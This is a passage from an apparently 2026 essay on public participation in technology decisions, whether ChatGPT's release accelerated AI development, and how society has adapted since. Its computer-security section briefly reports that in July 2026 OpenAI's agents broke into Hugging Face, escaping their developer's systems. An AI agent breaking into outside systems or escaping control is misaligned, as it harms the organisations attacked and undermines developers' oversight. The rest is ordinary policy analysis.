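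The debate may still have had some effect. A company deciding whether to launch a GM crop might have noticed 36,000 mostly hostile questionnaires, although it could also have read years of opinion polls. Rowe and colleagues point out that effects can appear months or years after an exercise ends, when they are hard to separate from the effects of other events. They therefore focused on how well the organisers ran the debate, hoping that a good process would usually lead to a better result. Many participants enjoyed the process, but the government made little use of what they said.

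### Nanotechnology and balanced information

The British organisers wanted to avoid the polarisation that had marked earlier arguments about GM crops. Many people expect balanced information to reduce polarisation because they assume that people disagree mostly because they don't yet know the facts. Nanotechnology, which builds materials and devices on the scale of individual molecules, offered a chance to test this assumption while most people still knew very little about the technology.

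Polls had found that the few Americans who said they knew about nanotechnology were much more likely than others to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers inferred that support would grow as more people learned about it, a prediction they called the "familiarity hypothesis". *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan et al., 2009) tested this in an experiment on about 1,850 people. One group read balanced information about the technology's possible risks and benefits before judging it, and another judged it without that information.

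The researchers had also measured whether people preferred individuals to look after themselves or the community to look after everyone, and whether they favoured hierarchy or equality. After reading the same information, people with individualistic and hierarchical values became more likely than similar people in the other group to think that the benefits outweighed the risks, while those with egalitarian and communitarian values became more likely to think the opposite. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* attributes this divergence to people's values guiding how they look for and interpret information.

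The experiment also suggests why the polls had been misleading. People who already knew about nanotechnology tended to hold individualistic and hierarchical values, and may have liked it for the same reasons they had read about it. Other people who learned the same facts would not necessarily like it too.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that informing the public early will produce agreement. But the people in the experiment only read a short text. Unlike a Danish consensus panel, they did not question experts, hear from someone with different values or write a recommendation together. No decision depended on their answers. The experiment gives organisers good reason to recruit people with different values and to expect disagreement about the evidence itself, but it did not test what happens when those people spend two weekends discussing it together.

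### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

British officials made more use of public participation when they considered mitochondrial donation, a new fertility treatment. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and have some DNA of their own. A woman with faulty mitochondrial DNA can pass on a severe or fatal disease to her children. In the treatment, doctors move the main genetic material from her egg, or from an embryo made with it, into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. The child inherits a very small amount of DNA from the donor and the rest from its parents, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

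In January 2012 two ministers asked the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment, to find out what the public thought of mitochondria replacement, according to the HFEA's advice to government, *Mitochondria replacement consultation*. No British clinic could legally offer the treatment, but Parliament had changed the law in 2008 so that ministers could propose regulations to allow it. The consultation therefore came before any use in patients and informed ministers' decision on whether to use that power.

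The HFEA used five methods, because it wanted both informed opinions and representative ones. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, describe them:

1. About 30 people in each of three cities attended two workshops, where they learned about the techniques and discussed them.
2. Interviewers surveyed 979 members of the public. Civil Service Quarterly's *Public dialogue solving an ethical dilemma* (2015) adds that they worked in 175 locations and used quotas to make the sample representative.
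3. The HFEA held open meetings in London and Manchester, which 92 people attended.
4. Anyone could answer an open questionnaire, and 1,836 people or organisations did.
5. Seven people with direct or family experience of mitochondrial disease took part in a focus group or an interview.

The different methods produced conflicting results. The HFEA reported broad support for allowing the treatment. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that campaigns against inheritable genetic changes, disputed this in *Broad Public Support for "3-Parent Babies" and Crossing the Human Germline*. It pointed to the open questionnaire, which included a question about how to regulate the treatment. Of the 1,143 people who answered that question, 551 said the government should not permit the treatment at all, by far the most popular answer.

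The HFEA had a sound reason for giving less weight to the open questionnaire, because people chose whether to answer it and the GM debate had shown how misleading such answers can be. The authority also measured public opinion through the workshops and the survey, which did not depend on volunteers in the same way. But a regulator that collects five sets of evidence can always emphasise whichever it prefers. The HFEA's weighting would have been more convincing if the authority had announced it beforehand.

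Watermeyer and Rowe judged the project a success overall. They thought the workshops were the best part and criticised the wording and order of some questions elsewhere in the project. They also noticed some apathy in the Cardiff workshop, where people doubted that their views would affect policy. They finished the evaluation in July 2013, too early to know whether those views had any effect.

The House of Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords agreed later that month. The HFEA licensed the first clinic, in Newcastle, in 2017, and approves each patient's treatment individually. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven women had given birth to eight babies after the treatment. That was more than twelve years after the consultation, and doctors still need to keep following the children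 to know how well the treatment has worked.

The consultation gave ministers evidence to use in Parliament, which may well have made the vote easier, but it probably did not persuade 382 MPs by itself. The HFEA also ran three scientific reviews of safety, and families affected by mitochondrial disease told MPs about children who had died. The government had shown an interest in the treatment before it consulted the public. Its response would have been a much better test of the workshop participants' influence if most of them had opposed the treatment.

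### Public input into AI systems

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran the clearest early trial of public participation in AI. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. The model criticises and compares its own answers using these principles, and Anthropic then trains it to prefer the answers that follow them better. Anthropic's employees had written the existing list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes what happened when the two organisations asked the public to write another.

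The researchers recruited about 1,000 people, chosen to be broadly representative of U.S. adults, and used Polis, an online system for finding points of agreement in a large group. Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements with wide support, combined those that overlapped and turned them into principles for training a model.

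About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in which constitution they used. The two did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. This was unusually good evidence that public input can change how a system behaves, because the researchers could build both versions and compare them, which a city can't do with an ordinance.

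The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. In its documentation for the Claude 3 models, released in March 2024, the company wrote that it had added a principle from this research about respecting disability rights. That is a real change, but it is one principle among dozens, and Anthropic decided which one to adopt. Claude was also already on sale when the public took part.

OpenAI did something similar in 2025, when it asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank a chatbot's possible answers to questions that involve values. It compared their choices with its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI made some changes and postponed or rejected others. It published these decisions, so outsiders can at least see that the exercise had some effect. The participants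 answered separately and did not try to persuade one another, so the exercise was closer to a detailed survey than to a citizens' panel.

Both companies asked people how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to release a more powerful one, how quickly to develop the next or what evidence of safety to require first. A company can take such advice without giving up any control over the decisions that matter most to people who worry about advanced AI. The Cambridge council, by contrast, asked its citizens whether the research should happen in their city at all, and it could have enforced a refusal.

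### What the influential exercises had in common

The Cambridge and mitochondrial donation exercises each fed into a specific decision by people with the legal power to make it. In Cambridge, the review board answered one question about P3 laboratories, and the council could put the answer into an ordinance within weeks. On mitochondrial donation, the HFEA was advising on regulations that ministers could lay before Parliament. The GM debate also preceded a decision, but its organisers asked about GM crops in general. Ministers had to approve or refuse particular crops, such as maize and beet, under European rules that relied on evidence about safety and the environment, so a finding that most people felt uneasy did not help ministers decide which crops to approve.

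In Cambridge, a moratorium also made the universities wait for a decision. This gave them a strong reason to cooperate with the board, and it kept the decision open while the board's members were learning. Companies that consult the public about AI have usually continued to develop and sell their models while they do so.

How early the public took part seems to have mattered less than whether officials were still willing to change their minds. The GM debate and the HFEA's consultation took place at a similar stage, after scientists had developed the technology but before farmers could grow the crops commercially or clinics could offer the treatment.

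Even these conclusions rest on a handful of cases that were not chosen at random. Writers remember the Cambridge hearings because a major industry grew up there afterwards. If the companies had gone to California, the hearings might now be cited as a warning against political interference. Many other towns have presumably held hearings that led to nothing and that no historian has studied. Careful evaluations are also rare. The team that studied the GM debate got the job only because it offered to work unpaid.

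Governments also choose when to consult. They may be more willing to ask the public about a treatment they already favour, or to offer a debate when a technology is so unpopular that they need to be seen listening. The mitochondrial consultation would then look influential because the reported public view matched what the government seemed to want, and the GM debate would look useless because it did not, even if neither had changed anybody's mind. The Cambridge vote is stronger evidence of public influence, partly because the council was divided 5–4 in July 1976 and unanimous seven months later, after the citizens had reported.

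For a better comparison, researchers would list similar decisions before anyone knew how they would turn out. Some, preferably chosen by lot, would include a citizens' panel, and the rest would not. Officials would write down their plans before the panel met, and researchers would later check how far the final decisions differed from those plans and whether the changes lasted. AI developers could run such a study more easily than most governments because they make many similar decisions about successive models in a short time.

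## Whether ChatGPT's release sped up AI development

Critics of early release usually have ChatGPT in mind. OpenAI put it on the web on 30 November 2022, and within months its largest competitors were launching or preparing chatbots. The release could have sped up AI by prompting companies to release systems they had already built, by drawing money and researchers into the field, or by making the models themselves improve faster. There is much better evidence that it prompted companies to release existing systems than that it made models improve faster.

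### A low-key launch

OpenAI described ChatGPT as a "research preview" and expected little from it. Willison (2023) quotes an account from The Atlantic in which many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch. Some of those who knew had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days. The company had not warned its board either, and Helen Toner, a member at the time, said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024).

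ChatGPT ran on a version of an existing model, GPT-3.5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates GPT-3.5 to March 2022, and OpenAI's business customers were already using it widely when ChatGPT was released. That is presumably why OpenAI did not publish safety testing as detailed as it later did for GPT-4.

OpenAI also feared that someone else would release a model first, as Sam Altman's October 2022 email to the board about a different model showed. Some observers suspect that OpenAI's staff had also heard about Claude, a chatbot that its rival Anthropic had built but not released. If so, ChatGPT was partly a response to a race as well as a cause of one, and Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back did less to prevent that race than it might have.

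OpenAI's rivals learned more about demand for chatbots from ChatGPT's release than they did about the technology. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said its technology was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called it "nothing revolutionary". But by January 2023 it had about 100 million users, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). No company had known that so many people wanted a chatbot.

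### How Google and Meta responded

Google had the most to lose, because people might ask a chatbot questions they would otherwise have typed into its search engine. In December 2022 its management declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the work of numerous groups and moved teams onto AI products.

According to a *New York Times* report carried by Deccan Herald and based partly on an internal slide presentation, a council of senior Google executives met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's launch to review the company's AI plans. The report also said that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, came back for several meetings and approved plans to put more chatbot features into search. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate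 a search engine with a chatbot.

The slides also listed Google's priorities for the search chatbot, which were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For some other products, Google would only try to reduce hateful, dangerous or false output, rather than prevent it. The *Times* also reported that Google had proposed a "green lane", a shorter process for assessing and reducing possible harms. At Meta, employees circulated memos asking the company to approve AI products faster.

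This evidence is strong because it comes from a company's own documents and employees, and the dates fit. Google launched its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. The reports don't show how much testing Google skipped, or whether its products were more harmful as a result. Some of the 20 products were probably already under way, since Google could hardly have started them all in two weeks.

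Google employees had been sending memos about adding chat to search for years. Managers had held back partly because a search engine that gives a single answer has less room for advertisements and may make the company liable if the answer is wrong. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, thought Google had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. ChatGPT gave Google that reason by threatening its main source of income.

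Microsoft is a weaker example of a company that changed course. It put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Office software in early 2023, but it had already invested in OpenAI and used OpenAI's image generator in its products. Its announcements mattered more for the pressure they put on Google.

### *Decoding Intentions* and the decision to hold back Claude

In October 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*. Toner, who was still on OpenAI's board, co-wrote it. The report is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say. It recommends "costly signals", which are promises or actions that would make the sender lose something if it backed down. A company that gives up income for safety sends a costly signal, but merely saying it cares about safety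 does not count.

The report compares OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a long document about GPT-4's risks when it released the model. Researchers liked the document, but the report concludes that it did little for OpenAI's reputation for caution, because ChatGPT had come out four months earlier. Rivals had since tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. The report cites Google's green lane as an example and says their behavior looked very much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

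Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. *Decoding Intentions* praised Anthropic for avoiding "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur", as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The comparison led to a confrontation between Altman and Toner shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman.

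The word "appeared" is appropriate because the report studIed signals and did not try to measure how much faster AI was moving. Newspapers had already reported its main example of corner-cutting. The report is useful mostly for its comparison, which shows that a company with a similar product could choose not to launch it.

Anthropic's choice to hold back Claude had a limited effect. Amodei said in 2024 that it was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", since a race began anyway. On a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, he said that "probably the world gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI. He has an interest in making the sacrifice look worthwhile, but his estimate is modest and about matches the gap between Claude's completion and ChatGPT's launch.

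### Releases, money and researchers

The pace of releases rose sharply. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring?* (2023) describes one week in March 2023 when OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic opened Claude to invited users, Google announced a medical model and tools for developers, and Tsinghua University in China released a chatbot. Epoch AI's records, which run to the end of 2025, list two models scoring above 100 on its capabilities index that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google made available to outsiders in 2022. The number rises to five in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, so the biggest rise came more than a year after ChatGPT's release. These figures include cheaper variants and minor updates, and the list is incomplete, so they show the direction better than the exact rate.

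In December 2025, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" of his own because Google's Gemini models were catching up. Fortune (2025) reports that in his memo he promised a new reasoning model the following week.

Investment grew even faster, though the available figures are separate deals and plans, not a consistent annual total:

| When | Deal or plan |
|---|---|
| By 2020 | Microsoft signs a $1 billion deal with OpenAI |
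| Before November 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invests $500 million in Anthropic |
| October 2022 | Stability AI, which makes image generators, raises $101 million |
| Early 2023 | Microsoft agrees to put $10 billion into OpenAI |
| Early 2023 | Adept raises $350 million, Anthropic $300 million from Google, and Character.AI $200 million |
| Mid-2024 | Anthropic's total from investors passes $7 billion |
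| Late 2025 | OpenAI has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of computing capacity, on annual revenue of about $13 billion |
| April 2026 | Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, is a $500 billion plan with 0.3 of a projected 9 gigawatts in operation |

The figures for FTX and Anthropic's total come from Perrigo, and those for early 2023 come from Stanford HAI. The figures for OpenAI's commitments and Stargate come from CSET's newsletter, CSET's *Worth Knowing*, and from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

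Investors were already putting hundreds of millions of dollars into AI companies before ChatGPT, as the table shows. But Microsoft's early-2023 deal with OpenAI was ten times the size of the one it had signed by 2020, and Stanford HAI reports that people called the months after ChatGPT's launch a "gold rush" for start-ups. ChatGPT's release very probably brought much of that money in sooner. It is harder to attribute the investments of 2025 and 2026 to the release, because by then investors had three years of later models and sales to judge by.

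The effect on researchers is less clear. In the year or so before January 2023, leading Google researchers had already left to found or join companies such as Character.AI, Cohere, Adept and Inflection, partly out of frustration that Google released so little. Anthropic grew from about 50 people in 2022 to about 500 in 2024, and ChatGPT must have helped it raise the money to pay them. But when a researcher moves from Google to Anthropic, or from OpenAI to Meta, as several did in 2025, the total number of AI researchers stays the same. The number of people who entered AI research from other subjects would be a better measure than the growth of any one company.

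### Whether the models improved faster

More products and more money don't necessarily make models improve faster. Epoch AI measures capability over time with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates model capability and test difficulty on a single scale, so researchers can compare models even if they have no tests in common. On the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150.

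According to Epoch AI, the best score among AI models rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, so the pace picked up about sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.6 in February 2024. The best score therefore hardly moved in the year when Google was most alarmed. Both scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, and Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are less reliable still, but the figures show no sign of a sudden jump after ChatGPT's release.

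Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause of the speed-up is reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

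The three measures that sped up mostly test mathematics and programming. Computers can easily check answers in those subjects, so developers can train a model by rewarding it for correct ones, a method called reinforcement learning. This pattern suggests that a new training method explains the speedup more than a general increase in effort, which might have improved results more evenly. But several changes came within a few months of one another, including longer computation for each answer, and Epoch AI does not claim to have separated their effects.

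Defenders of the acceleration claim can reply that companies need time to hire researchers, build data centres and train models, so a surge of investment in early 2023 might well show results in the spring of 2024. Reasoning models also take a lot of computing power to train and run. This is a fair reply, but it makes the claim hard to test, because many other causes could explain a speed-up a year or two later equally well.

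One of those causes is a trend in computing that began before ChatGPT. Before leaving OpenAI in late 2020, Amodei helped show that models improve when developers train them with more data and computing power. Any company that believed this result then had a reason to build bigger models, whether or not the public could use them. Paying for those models was difficult. Amodei estimated that training Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million, and he expected the most advanced models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each. If the trend continued, models in the next generation would cost about $10 billion.

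Public release has probably sped up AI research most by making investors more willing to pay for expensive models. Investors might have funded the cheaper models even without a successful product, but they would have been much more reluctant to fund the expensive ones. ChatGPT proved that people would use a chatbot, and by late 2025 OpenAI was predicting nearly $10 billion in revenue from it that year. This effect depends on years of sales as well as the launch.

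Release can also help a developer more directly. Riedl pointed out that OpenAI had spent two years collecting users' ratings of its models' answers and training on them, which gave it an advantage over companies that kept their models private. But competition also made companies more secretive, which slows rivals' progress because they have to rediscover what others withhold. OpenAI gave "the competitive landscape" as one reason for withholding GPT-4's size and training method.

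### What would have happened without ChatGPT

By the autumn of 2022, AI companies already had most of what they needed to race. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and had outsiders testing how it could be misused. Anthropic had Claude. Google had trained PaLM, a language model that Epoch AI scores at 114.6, compared with 118.6 for GPT-3.5. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Google had also been offering the public a limited version of its chatbot LaMDA since August. Blake Lemoine, a former employee, said Google had planned a full release by the end of the year.

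Meta had already released two systems to the public. Its chatbot BlenderBot came out three months before ChatGPT, and LeCun later said people found it boring "because it was made safe". In November Meta released Galactica, a model for scientists. Critics showed that it produced inaccurate and sometimes biased summaries of research, and Meta took it down after three days.

These systems show that the technology was widely available, and people cite them to argue that ChatGPT made little difference. But BlenderBot and Galactica also show that a public release does not automatically start a race, since neither made Google declare an emergency. Starting the race also took a chatbot that people liked and a company willing to tolerate its mistakes. Galactica's reception may even have made large companies more cautious. They had already been cautious since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot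 Tay within a day because users had got it to make racist remarks.

Without ChatGPT, another popular chatbot would probably have appeared soon. OpenAI could have launched GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 as its first popular chatbot, and the stronger model might have caused a greater shock. By January 2023 the start-ups You.com and Perplexity were offering search engines with chatbots. Google might have released LaMDA, although its record suggests it would have delayed again.

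On this evidence, ChatGPT probably brought the commercial race forward by several months, perhaps as much as a year. It was the main cause of the rush at Google in the winter of 2022–23, and it contributed substantially to the timing of the investment that followed. It probably contributed little to the faster growth in AI capabilities since 2024, though nobody has measured this. Google's launch schedules and computing budgets from before November 2022 would allow a better estimate, because they would show what the company had already decided to do.

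This estimate covers only ChatGPT's launch, and an estimate for the general practice of releasing AI products would be higher. The most likely substitute for ChatGPT was another OpenAI product, so the argument that GPT-4 would have had the same effect a few months later doesn't defend OpenAI's policy. Anthropic held back on its own, but a much longer delay would have required OpenAI, Google and the start-ups all to hold back at the same time.

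## How far society has adapted since ChatGPT

By 30 November 2026, ChatGPT had been public for four years. Supporters of early release expected people and institutions to use such a period to prepare for stronger systems, and there is now a record of what happened in law, schools, work and computer security. That record can't show how much of the change the release caused, because no similar society went without chatbots for the same four years. Some of the changes had begun before ChatGPT, and published tests and demonstrations might have prompted others without a public release.

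### Law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT launched. The proposal sorted AI systems by what their makers intended them to do. Software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, while spam filters would face hardly any. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do both jobs and thousands of others.

EU governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT appeared. After months of negotiation, they adopted a joint position six days after the launch. It covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out later how the rules would apply. ChatGPT made the subject much more urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the developers of large general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct, and Parliament and the governments compromised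 that December. The final law requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, three years and eight months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI began releasing Astra about a month later.

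The Act is probably the best example of a public release helping lawmakers, because they learned from ChatGPT what their original categories had missed. They could apply the lesson quickly only because they were already considering a bill. If the Commission had started after ChatGPT's release and the process had taken as long, it would not have gained its powers until 2028.

U.S. states have passed many of the new rules. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Education Week's *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools* (2026) reports that seven states have recently passed laws on devices and digital tools in classrooms, and Utah has banned schools from using AI to grade students' work.

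### Schools

New York City, which has the largest school system in the United States, banned ChatGPT from school networks and devices within weeks of its release. The ban began in January 2023 because of concerns about safety and accuracy and was lifted on 18 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* (2023), schools chancellor Banks said that schools had always been able to request access, as they could for YouTube. He thought the initial caution was justified but that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students. He promised teachers a toolkit and a shared collection of examples.

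On 2 September 2026, under a new mayor and chancellor, New York City changed course again and announced a one-year moratorium on the use of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) by students from pre-school to eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. It covers nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the total, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). Up to 50,000 high school students can use one of five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, often for only 10 or 20 minutes at a time. All high school students will get two 45-minute lessons a year on AI's risks and uses. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English can be exempt from the limits.

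New York City has changed its rules twice in less than four years, which may mean that it is learning or that it is following public opinion. Education Week links the latest change to a national backlash against technology in schools. One state senator who supported it said the authorities had responded too slowly to smartphones and social media, so he was applying a lesson from an earlier technology. Jean-Claude Brizard, who runs the education non-profit Digital Promise, called the new policy a "knee-jerk reaction", much as Banks had described the fear behind the ban of 2023. The leader of a parents' group thought it too weak because the limits on screen time were only recommendations. Days before term started, schools still did not know which tools they would lose, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026).

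The 2026 policy has one advantage over both 2023 decisions. It expires after a year, and a coalition of students, parents, teachers and experts must assess the moratorium and the pilots and publish recommendations. But the city's announcement does not mention comparison classes, so the coalition may struggle to tell whether the pupils who used AI learned more than they would have without it.

Brizard also worried that a ban would hurt poorer children most, because richer ones would learn to use AI at home. A gap in AI use has opened, but it appeared before the moratorium. *Higher-Income Parents More Likely to Use AI* (2026), a national survey by the American research organisation RAND, found that 57 percent of teenagers in families earning at least $150,000 used AI for homework in spring 2026, against 43 percent in families earning under $50,000. A year earlier, both figures were about 39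 percent. It isn't clear which group is better off. RAND cautions that pupils may learn less if they use AI freely on their first attempt at an assignment.

Nationally, official guidance has spread much further than clear rules. At least 37 states have published AI guidance for schools, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). Yet half of schools have no AI policy, and only 6 percent of teachers call their school's policy clear, even though four in five students use AI for schoolwork. These figures come from Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Constantin's *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (2026). In RAND's *Schools, Cell Phones, and AI* (2026), only about a third of students said their school had schoolwide rules on AI, and many did not know.

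Adopting a rule also doesn't ensure that it works. RAND found that nearly all American schools now restrict mobile phones, but about 60 percent of teenagers still check theirs during lessons, and there is little evidence on how well the restrictions work. Schools have had many more years to deal with phones than with chatbots.

### Work

Companies have generally adopted AI more slowly than students. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from just under 4 percent in autumn 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025, and has continued to grow since. The survey counts businesses, most of which are small, so it misses employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

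AI may already be reducing employment among some young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from a large American payroll company to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Employment in this group had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 relative to people of the same age in less exposed work. Employment among older workers in the exposed occupations had not fallen similarly.

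This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because the economists compared groups of workers and allowed for changes that affected a whole company. Software firms might still have cut junior jobs for other reasons, such as higher interest rates or having hired too many people during the pandemic. Even if AI caused the whole decline, society would still need to adapt to it, by finding new ways for young people to gain experience or by retraining those whose jobs have gone.

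Teachers are one group of workers whose retraining researchers have followed closely. They now have to set and mark assignments that a chatbot could do, though they are not losing their jobs to chatbots. A survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, reported in GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), put the share of teachers who used AI during the 2024–25 school year at 85 percent. Schools had offered training or information on the subject to only about half of teachers.

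More teachers are receiving AI training. According to Heubeck (2026), in *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?*, the share who had received none fell from almost 60 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent a year later and 42 percent in early 2026. Only 9 percent had ongoing training. In the same survey, 37 percent were only slightly eager, or not eager at all, to learn about using AI in their teaching. The head of a Connecticut high school told Heubeck that his staff had begun with ways to save time, such as drafting emails to parents, and that using AI in teaching itself had been harder to cover.

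Wealthier school districts have also moved faster. In autumn 2024, 67 percent of low-poverty districts trained their teachers in AI, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty districts, according to RAND figures quoted by K-12 Dive. The researchers did not expect the gap to close soon.

Many teachers have no instructions for using AI. Malek Ash and Senseman surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in early 2026 for *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, and found that 18 percent had formal guidance on using AI for at least one of ten tasks. Another 48 percent had only informal guidance, such as a conversation with a manager, and 34 percent had none. On marking and feedback, where a mistake directly affects a pupil, 58 percent had no guidance. The survey took place more than three years after the release of ChatGPT, which teachers had noticed almost immediately.

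### Computer security

Security specialists have more practice than most at adapting to new threats, and part of their response was fast. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's launch, the American research agency DARPA announced a competition to build AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. In the final, two years later, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws.

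A software fix protects people only once they install it. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited. AI can shorten the time needed to write a fix, but a hospital may still have to test it on old equipment and find a quiet night to install it. If attackers use AI to exploit a flaw within hours of learning about it, defenders who still take a few weeks to install fixes will be less protected than before.

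The events of 2026 suggest that practice has fallen behind. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a technology company whose staff understood AI far better than most organisations do. A town council or small hospital would probably have been easier to break into. OpenAI responded by moving engineers to security work, which may prevent another escape from its own systems but doesn't help a council defend itself against agents that escape from another developer's. Some developers now give selected defenders early access to their strongest models, but those defenders can't install updates on everyone else's systems.

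One break-in doesn't show how well defenders are doing in general, and broader evidence is hard to find. When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework for measuring resilience on Australia, they found a useful index for health emergencies but no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. They concluded that Australia should strengthen its cybersecurity workforce and that government bodies should follow good security practice more consistently. These problems are familiar, and a country could have worked on them before seeing any AI model.

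### Familiarity, concern and trust

Many more people know about AI than did in 2022. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of US adults who had heard a lot about it rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 47 percent in 2025. In the months after ChatGPT's release, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use rose from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent the following summer. It then stayed close to 50 percent until 2025, even though people continued to hear more about AI.

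Americans' trust in AI companies seems to have fallen, although the decline may have begun before ChatGPT. The communications firm Edelman found that the share who trusted these companies dropped from 50 percent in 2019 to 35 percent in 2024. Sam Altman partly blames the industry. In Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, he complained that people building AI had talked about a 25 percent chance of destroying the world while racing ahead, and had explained the benefits poorly. He may be right that this reduced trust, but if the risk is real, people who trust the companies less after hearing about it have understood something important.

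None of these surveys measures how well people can adapt. Two-thirds of the students RAND surveyed, for example, were at least somewhat concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking, yet the share using it kept rising. A student who worries about relying on a chatbot still has homework due tomorrow, classmates who use one and a school with no clear rules. More warnings won't change these circumstances, but a teacher might by setting work that is worth doing without AI.

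Educators' confidence can be misleading too. Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a survey for IBM, found that 94 percent of educators said they were at least somewhat familiar with AI and 83 percent felt prepared to teach students about it. But a few months earlier, Heubeck reported that 42 percent of teachers had received no AI training, though some had no doubt taught themselves. Among the parents surveyed, 81 percent were familiar with AI, but only 16 percent thought schools were adapting well to it. Although 77 percent wanted a say in how schools teach their children about AI, just 20 percent had clear information about what the schools were doing.

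Public awareness probably does help get governments to act. Elected officials are more likely to fund preparation if voters are worried, and the backlash against classroom technology has already changed the rules in New York and Los Angeles. But voters can push a government to act without knowing what would work, so a law or ban passed in response may do little to reduce the harm.

### What a proper measure would contain

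Gandhi and colleagues designed their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework to measure a country's readiness directly. The method has two steps. Assessors first decide what makes a society more or less likely to suffer harm from a particular danger. They then choose things they can count or grade that show how much of each quality it has. The framework groups these indicators under three headings:

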